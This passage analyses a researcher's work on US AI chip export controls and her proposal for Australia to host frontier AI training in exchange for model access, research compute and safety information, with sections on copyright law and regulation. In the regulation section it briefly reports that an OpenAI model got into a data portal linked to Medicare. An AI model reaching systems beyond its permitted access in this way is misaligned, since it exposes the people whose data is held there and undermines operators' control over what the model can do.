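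In November 2025, Egan featured in Lemos (2025), *Microsoft Backs Massive AI Push in UAE, Raising Security Concerns*, an article in the trade publication Dark Reading about Microsoft's expansion in the UAE. CNAS's notice of the article does not include her comments. Her July report had treated Microsoft's earlier work with G42, especially their $1 billion data centre in Kenya, as a useful model. Such joint projects could bring American AI to poorer countries while leaving an American company enough control to enforce the safeguards.

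### The 15% arrangement with Nvidia and AMD

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Egan discussed the decision on a Lawfare podcast, but CNAS's notice of the interview does not record what she said.

The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the strategy she had published about two weeks earlier. One of its three goals was to keep China from obtaining American compute that could give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, was slow at training but well suited to inference, and Egan had stressed that newer "reasoning" models gain much of their ability by using more compute while they answer. A payment to the US government does not change what a Chinese buyer can do with the chip. In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell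 China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

### The dispute over chip sales

Supporters of wide sales think the greater danger is losing the market. The consultancy American Global Strategies argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that American AI must win on quantity and price as well as performance, because China is closing the gap and giving away capable language models. The cloud company Oracle said that the Diffusion Framework would mainly help Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese firms. Brazil's experience offers some support for this view. The country allowed Huawei into its 5G networks despite American pressure, partly because Huawei was much cheaper.

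Those who favour tighter controls reply that a chip sold abroad may end up serving a rival's army or its leading AI companies. Egan agrees with them about China, but for most other countries she sides with the supporters of wide sales, provided that the buyers accept safeguards. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly presents the Gulf partnerships as a chance to build security and accountability into new data centres before Chinese alternatives improve.

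So far there is more evidence of resentment than of lost sales. Poland, Israel and India all objected to their place in the Framework, and the European Commission hopes to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for its own AI data centres. But in mid-2025 Egan found no viable alternative to American-designed chips. Even Huawei's best chips had reportedly come largely from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through a shell company that evaded the controls.

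China created its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Some supporters of selling these chips to China argue that the controls push Beijing to build its own chip industry. The controls may have sped up that effort, but selling to China now would be unlikely to persuade it to stop.

#### Smuggling and Chinese models

Smuggling is the best evidence that the controls have worked poorly. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Journalists had documented three shipments, the smallest worth $103 million. At about $50,000 a chip, the price in one of those shipments, all 140,000 would have cost $7 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, had $57 million for enforcement in 2024.

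An opponent of controls could cite these figures as evidence that they don't work, while Egan concludes that the government has not paid to enforce the controls. The high prices suggest that the controls at least make chips scarce and expensive in China. Egan wants more staff for BIS and research into chips whose location can be verified. In one design, a server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to China.

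Chinese models are harder to interpret as evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance. Egan says this fits the usual fall in costs, since it costs less to match an existing model than to develop the first one. But on the eight-month trend, four months would reduce the compute needed by only about 30%. Any larger reduction needs another explanation, and she mentions the widespread belief that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's model, perhaps by training on its answers. Chip controls cannot prevent this kind of copying, but they could still limit how many people DeepSeek can serve and how many experiments it can run. Its chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

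Egan expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect. Testing this fairly would take several years of consistent enforcement, but the US government has repeatedly changed the rules. The other half of her strategy, selling American chips widely abroad, can be tested once Huawei is able to export competitive chips in large numbers. If countries with good access to American chips then kept buying them while countries under tight limits switched to Huawei, the case for wide sales would be much stronger. If buyers mostly chose on price, American restraint in 2025 would have made little difference.

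#### The November 2026 rule

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is renting it. According to CNAS, BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access by Chinese companies on 16 November 2026. An agency can usually put such a rule into force before collecting public comments and revise it later.

The rule addresses the gap that Egan and Heim had described in 2023. Egan and Michaels had made closing it one of their five objectives. The rule also matters for the Gulf agreements, because the case for selling chips there depends on someone being able to keep Chinese developers from using them. The rule is too recent to show whether cloud companies can do that. The most useful evidence would be how often they identify a Chinese customer behind a foreign subsidiary or shell company, and how often journalists find one they missed.

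## The case for hosting AI training in Australia

Egan's work on chip exports examined which countries the United States should supply. In 2026 she turned to what her own country, Australia, could ask for in return for hosting the chips. She first made the argument in *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future*, published in The Strategist on 30 March 2026, and developed it in her August interview with Walker.

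Egan wants AI companies to train frontier models in Australian data centres that draw several gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The companies would pay for everything. American technology companies planned to invest more than US$650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, and she wants some of that money to speed up Australia's move to clean energy. She does not want Australia to develop its own frontier model, because it would cost billions and fall behind within months.

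### What Australia would ask for

In return for letting companies train models there, Egan would have the Australian government ask for:

- guaranteed access to frontier models for Australians;
- a small share of the compute for public-interest research by people outside the companies;
- information for the Australian AI Safety Institute, including reports of incidents with models that the companies have not released.

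She thinks unreleased models matter most for safety because they are the most capable and have the fewest safeguards. The research share is meant to stop rising prices from shutting out academics. She expects AI companies to object that outsiders would waste scarce chips, and replies that Australia needs more people who know how to use them.

Egan complains that people use "sovereignty" to mean whatever suits them. Under her own definition, which borrows partly from British thinking, Australia is sovereign if it has access to frontier AI that nobody can easily cut off, captures some of the value, and can influence where the technology goes. Her definition doesn't include ownership, and she doesn't much mind whether American or Australian companies own the data centres.

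### Do the most advanced models matter?

If they don't, most of the bargain is pointless. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and the best of these come from China. Walker estimated that they trail the leading American models by about four months. Egan added that American companies keep their best models to themselves for another two or three months, so the full gap is six or seven months.

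She thinks six months is a long time when AI agents work at machine speed. An older model is like a bright intern whose work someone must always check. She expects most of the economic value to come from frontier models, which are more like experts who rarely need checking. The gap could also widen if American companies get better at preventing *distillation* (training a model on a rival's answers) or if AI begins to speed up its own development. China might also stop its companies from releasing their best models, since users can easily strip out the safeguards.

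Her case is strongest in cyber security, where a defender with an older model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, which first offered its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a few mostly American firms, while Australian organisations had to wait. The same delay would matter little to a company that wants help with its accounts.

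The best counterargument is that American models are unreliable because the US government can cut off foreign access to them. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everybody. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, conclude that Australia should not depend on technology "whose off-switch is in another country". They support more data centres, but also want a national back-up built on trusted open models, perhaps with Britain and Canada.

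Merchant replies that a lagging model is too far behind to substitute for a frontier one. That is true against a well-equipped attacker, but a hospital that suddenly lost its AI system would much rather have last year's model than none. Such a back-up would cost far less than a frontier model and would not conflict with Egan's plan, since she warns only against relying entirely on open models.

Egan named three developments that would change her mind about the frontier:

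- thieves steal model weights (the trained parameters) so often that the best models spread anyway;
- AI progress stalls, so that followers catch up;
- the United States thoroughly blocks distillation and Chinese models keep improving just as fast.

The last would be the most informative, because nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying.

### Training or inference?

Egan prefers training compute because it is harder to move than inference compute. Once a company has built five gigawatts of power supply and a training cluster in one place, it has good reason to expand there and finds it costly to leave, so the host can ask for more in return.

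She contrasts this with the view of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy. As she describes it, he wants countries to build inference compute and trade it for a promise that their citizens can use the models that run on it. In his view, a country needs to use the models, and it matters little who trains them. Egan adds that Leicht recently told her he was becoming more enthusiastic about training, so their disagreement may now be small.

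Training and inference compute protect against different problems. A training cluster gives Australia more to bargain with, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the finished model for Australians. Inference compute on Australian soil would help in a crisis, provided the operator kept it running. Merchant points out that American companies control most of it. Amazon Web Services, for example, will run the A$2 billion cloud platform for Australia's top secret data. She therefore wants the Australian government to approve American data centres only if they run inference for Australians, and also to offer sites for training.

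Egan agrees that the most sensitive government work should run onshore. Her example is El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory that has its own copy of an OpenAI model. Walker objected that such work would need only a small fraction of the compute she has in mind, so it could not justify a huge industry. She accepted that this part of the case depends on the first, because Australia would need some influence over an AI company to get a copy of its best model.

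### Would Washington retaliate?

If Washington stopped American companies from offering their best models abroad, Australia could respond by cutting off the companies' data centres. The companies might then lobby on Australia's behalf. Walker suggested that they might instead ask Washington for help, and that Washington would punish Australia in an unrelated area, such as trade.

Egan called this a genuine concern. She compared Australia with the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch withheld those machines to win concessions, she would expect a trade war, which the United States would probably win. Hard bargaining would probably fail for Australia too. She hopes instead that the companies will advocate for Australia in Washington and that American officials will think of the country as a partner. She cites Pine Gap, the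 joint intelligence base in central Australia, as a precedent.

This concession limits what a contract could do. Egan had suggested imposing financial penalties on a company that withheld its models, or making its energy supply conditional on access to them. Those terms could work against a company that neglected Australia for commercial reasons, but enforcing them against one obeying an American order would be the kind of hard bargaining she expects to fail. In a case like the June order, Australia would have to rely on persuasion, and the companies would have to persuade their own government quickly.

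### How much compute is enough?

Egan had heard others suggest that Australia could have aimed for 20 to 30% of the world's compute. Walker worked out what this would mean if the world had 100 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030:

20–30% × 100 GW = 20–30 GW.

Australia has about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds and would need 13 to 20 times as much. If half the world's compute were in the United States, Australia would also need about half of the rest. Walker thought this almost unachievable.

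Egan replied that Australia needs to matter to a company, and can do so with far less capacity. OpenAI's internal estimates for 2027 imply about 6 gigawatts for training. Half of that, 3 gigawatts, would be twice Australia's present capacity. Asked what the country could build in two or three years if it did everything right, she guessed 6 gigawatts. She would speed up construction by combining federal, state and local approvals in special zones, and cited the AdBlue response as evidence that the government can move fast.

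Three gigawatts is a much more plausible target, but the share would not stay at half. Egan says training the most capable models takes ever more compute, so Australia would have to keep building to remain as important. AI companies could also train in Japan, which already allows training on copyrighted works and may soon restart reactors with up to 11 gigawatts of capacity, or move inference abroad to make room for training at home. In March Egan wrote that "Australia needs AI companies more than AI companies need Australia", which fits poorly with her later claim that a first mover could ask for a lot. Both can be true only if Australia offers something scarce. Egan thinks it can offer fast construction in a member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

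### Energy and water

A 3-gigawatt cluster running all year would use about 26 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly a tenth of what Australia now generates. Solar farms produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so supplying the cluster from solar alone would take around 12 gigawatts of panels, plus storage for nighttime. Egan says AI companies are already agreeing to cover any rise they cause in household energy prices, and that their demand would make clean-energy projects safer investments. But the projects would compete with the rest of the energy transition for workers and grid connections.

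She also argues that Australian data centres would not add to the world's computing power. Chips are scarce, so a chip in Australia would otherwise run somewhere with dirtier electricity. This is true as long as the supply of chips limits construction. But she says elsewhere that Australia could help the United States overcome its energy shortage, and if energy is the limit, Australian sites would let companies run more chips in total.

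The government's plan, announced in July, would require large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they take out and meet standards for water efficiency, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The period over which power is balanced matters, because a yearly balance would not guarantee enough power on a still winter evening. Water could be a difficulty in the remote, dry places that suit solar power. Cooling systems that recirculate their water use much less of it, but often need more electricity.

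Walker raised the danger of attack, since data centres in the Gulf had become targets during that year's war between the United States and Iran. Egan suggested separating clusters with ten kilometres of solar panels and linking them with fast connections. She doubted this would add much to the cost, but wasn't sure.

### Safety and international agreements

Egan doubts that Australia can influence AI through regulation alone. Its market is too small for companies to change their products worldwide to suit it, as they sometimes do for the European Union. She thinks companies talk to the Australian AI Safety Institute partly because they hope to build in Australia, and that they would lose interest if they chose another country.

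The government is now trying regulation instead of bargaining. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The announcement came after an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. These duties cover much of the information Egan hoped to get by bargaining. Australia will have needed less leverage than she thought if companies comply, but her doubts will look justified if they delay their best models in Australia or withhold what they know about unreleased ones.

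She is also interested in agreements between countries. In July 2026 she attended a Vatican meeting of Nobel laureates and religious figures on AI and nuclear war. The meeting's Rome Declaration urged countries and companies not to let AI improve itself repeatedly unless they could first monitor, understand and stop the process. The same month, researchers at the major American AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help create ways to control the pace of AI development.

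Rivals who distrust each other will sign such an agreement only if they can check that the others comply. Egan's example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and under water. It left out underground tests because seismologists could not reliably tell them from earthquakes. Better detection later made a comprehensive ban possible, but technology alone was not enough. Countries began signing that ban in 1996, and it has still not come into force.

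Egan considers compute the most promising thing to check in AI. Some chips already contain a protected area that can produce a cryptographic statement about their work. Inspectors might use this to confirm that a cluster was running a finished model rather than training a new one, without seeing the company's data. Egan estimates that only about 50 people are working on such tools.

Walker asked whether China would trust a close American ally to host the compute for such a scheme. Egan answered that good tools should make trust in the host unnecessary, and that many countries should develop and test them together. She wants the Australian AI Safety Institute to contribute to that work whether or not Australia hosts any training, so the work does not strengthen the case for building data centres in Australia.

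### Copyright

The main legal obstacle is that Australia has neither a broad fair-use rule nor an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Companies therefore can't freely train models there on material from the internet. Australian copyright law also protects foreign works, so a developer would need permission for far more than Australian books and songs.

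Egan says the companies could afford to pay, but fear the precedent. In the United States they rely on *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. One factor American courts consider is whether the copying harms the market for licences. If a company bought training licences in Australia, opponents could cite them as proof that such a market exists, and the company might then owe money for all its earlier training. Egan calls this a "red line". She suggests that companies pay into a fund for creators that operates outside copyright law, and she likes a proposal from Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, for a separate government permit to train.

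Some evidence supports her view that companies object to licences more than to spending money. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money for content in July. But AI companies already buy some licences. OpenAI, for example, signed a content deal with News Corp in 2024. A few chosen deals are less dangerous to them than a law that requires permission for everything, though such deals make it harder to argue that no market exists. Walker wondered whether the companies were using Australia to help their position in American courts. Neither he nor Egan had seen anyone calculate what the precedent would cost.

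Creators object to losing control as well as income. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, says that no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, says the organisation wants training to happen in Australia and will negotiate a price. In a joint letter to Albanese, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders opposed letting companies train in exchange for payments into a fund. Such a scheme would let companies take work without asking and leave creators with little power to bargain over its value.

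Egan sympathises with creators, but points out that companies train on Australian work overseas anyway, so the present law drives away investment without protecting anyone. This is a good argument that the law achieves little for creators now, but a weaker one for giving up their right to refuse, which could become valuable if American courts ruled against the companies.

She raises a less familiar problem with inference. Australian law allows temporary copies made as part of a technical process. She stresses that she is not a lawyer, but she doubts that this covers AI systems that remember works between sessions, or models whose training would have broken Australian law. Despite this risk, Anthropic agreed in September to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data-centre hub in Queensland, where it is expected to run its models but not train them unless the law changes, according to Information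 Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

### Australian policy since July 2026

The government wants both AI training in Australia and strong copyright protection. In October 2025 it ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. On 15 July 2026 it set up an Office of AI in Egan's former department to write the new standards and "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The same day, Albanese said that artists must control the use and price of their work and called anything less "theft".

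In September an independent senator, David Pocock, revealed two options that the government had been consulting on privately. Under one, a company that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on any other work whose owner had not digitally protected it. Under the other, industry bodies would license whole categories of work, including work by non-members. Creators who didn't want their work used would have to opt out under both. The conservative opposition, the Coalition, called this the exception the government had ruled out.

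By late November the Coalition had agreed to support a change to copyright law for AI, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules. The committee did not say how payment would work. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, expects a draft law in early 2027 and reports that a law firm is investigating a class action against several AI companies, which would argue that the companies needed consent.

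In August, Egan said Australia had "a month or months, rather than a year" to make a clear commitment. The government has committed to the goal but has not settled the legal terms that companies say they need. How the companies respond to those terms will test her account of their motives. Both September options involve deals with rights holders, which she says the companies cannot risk. If they accept such deals and start building training clusters, their red line was a bargaining position. If they refuse but agree to pay a similar amount into a separate fund, she was right that they care more about the form of payment than the amount.
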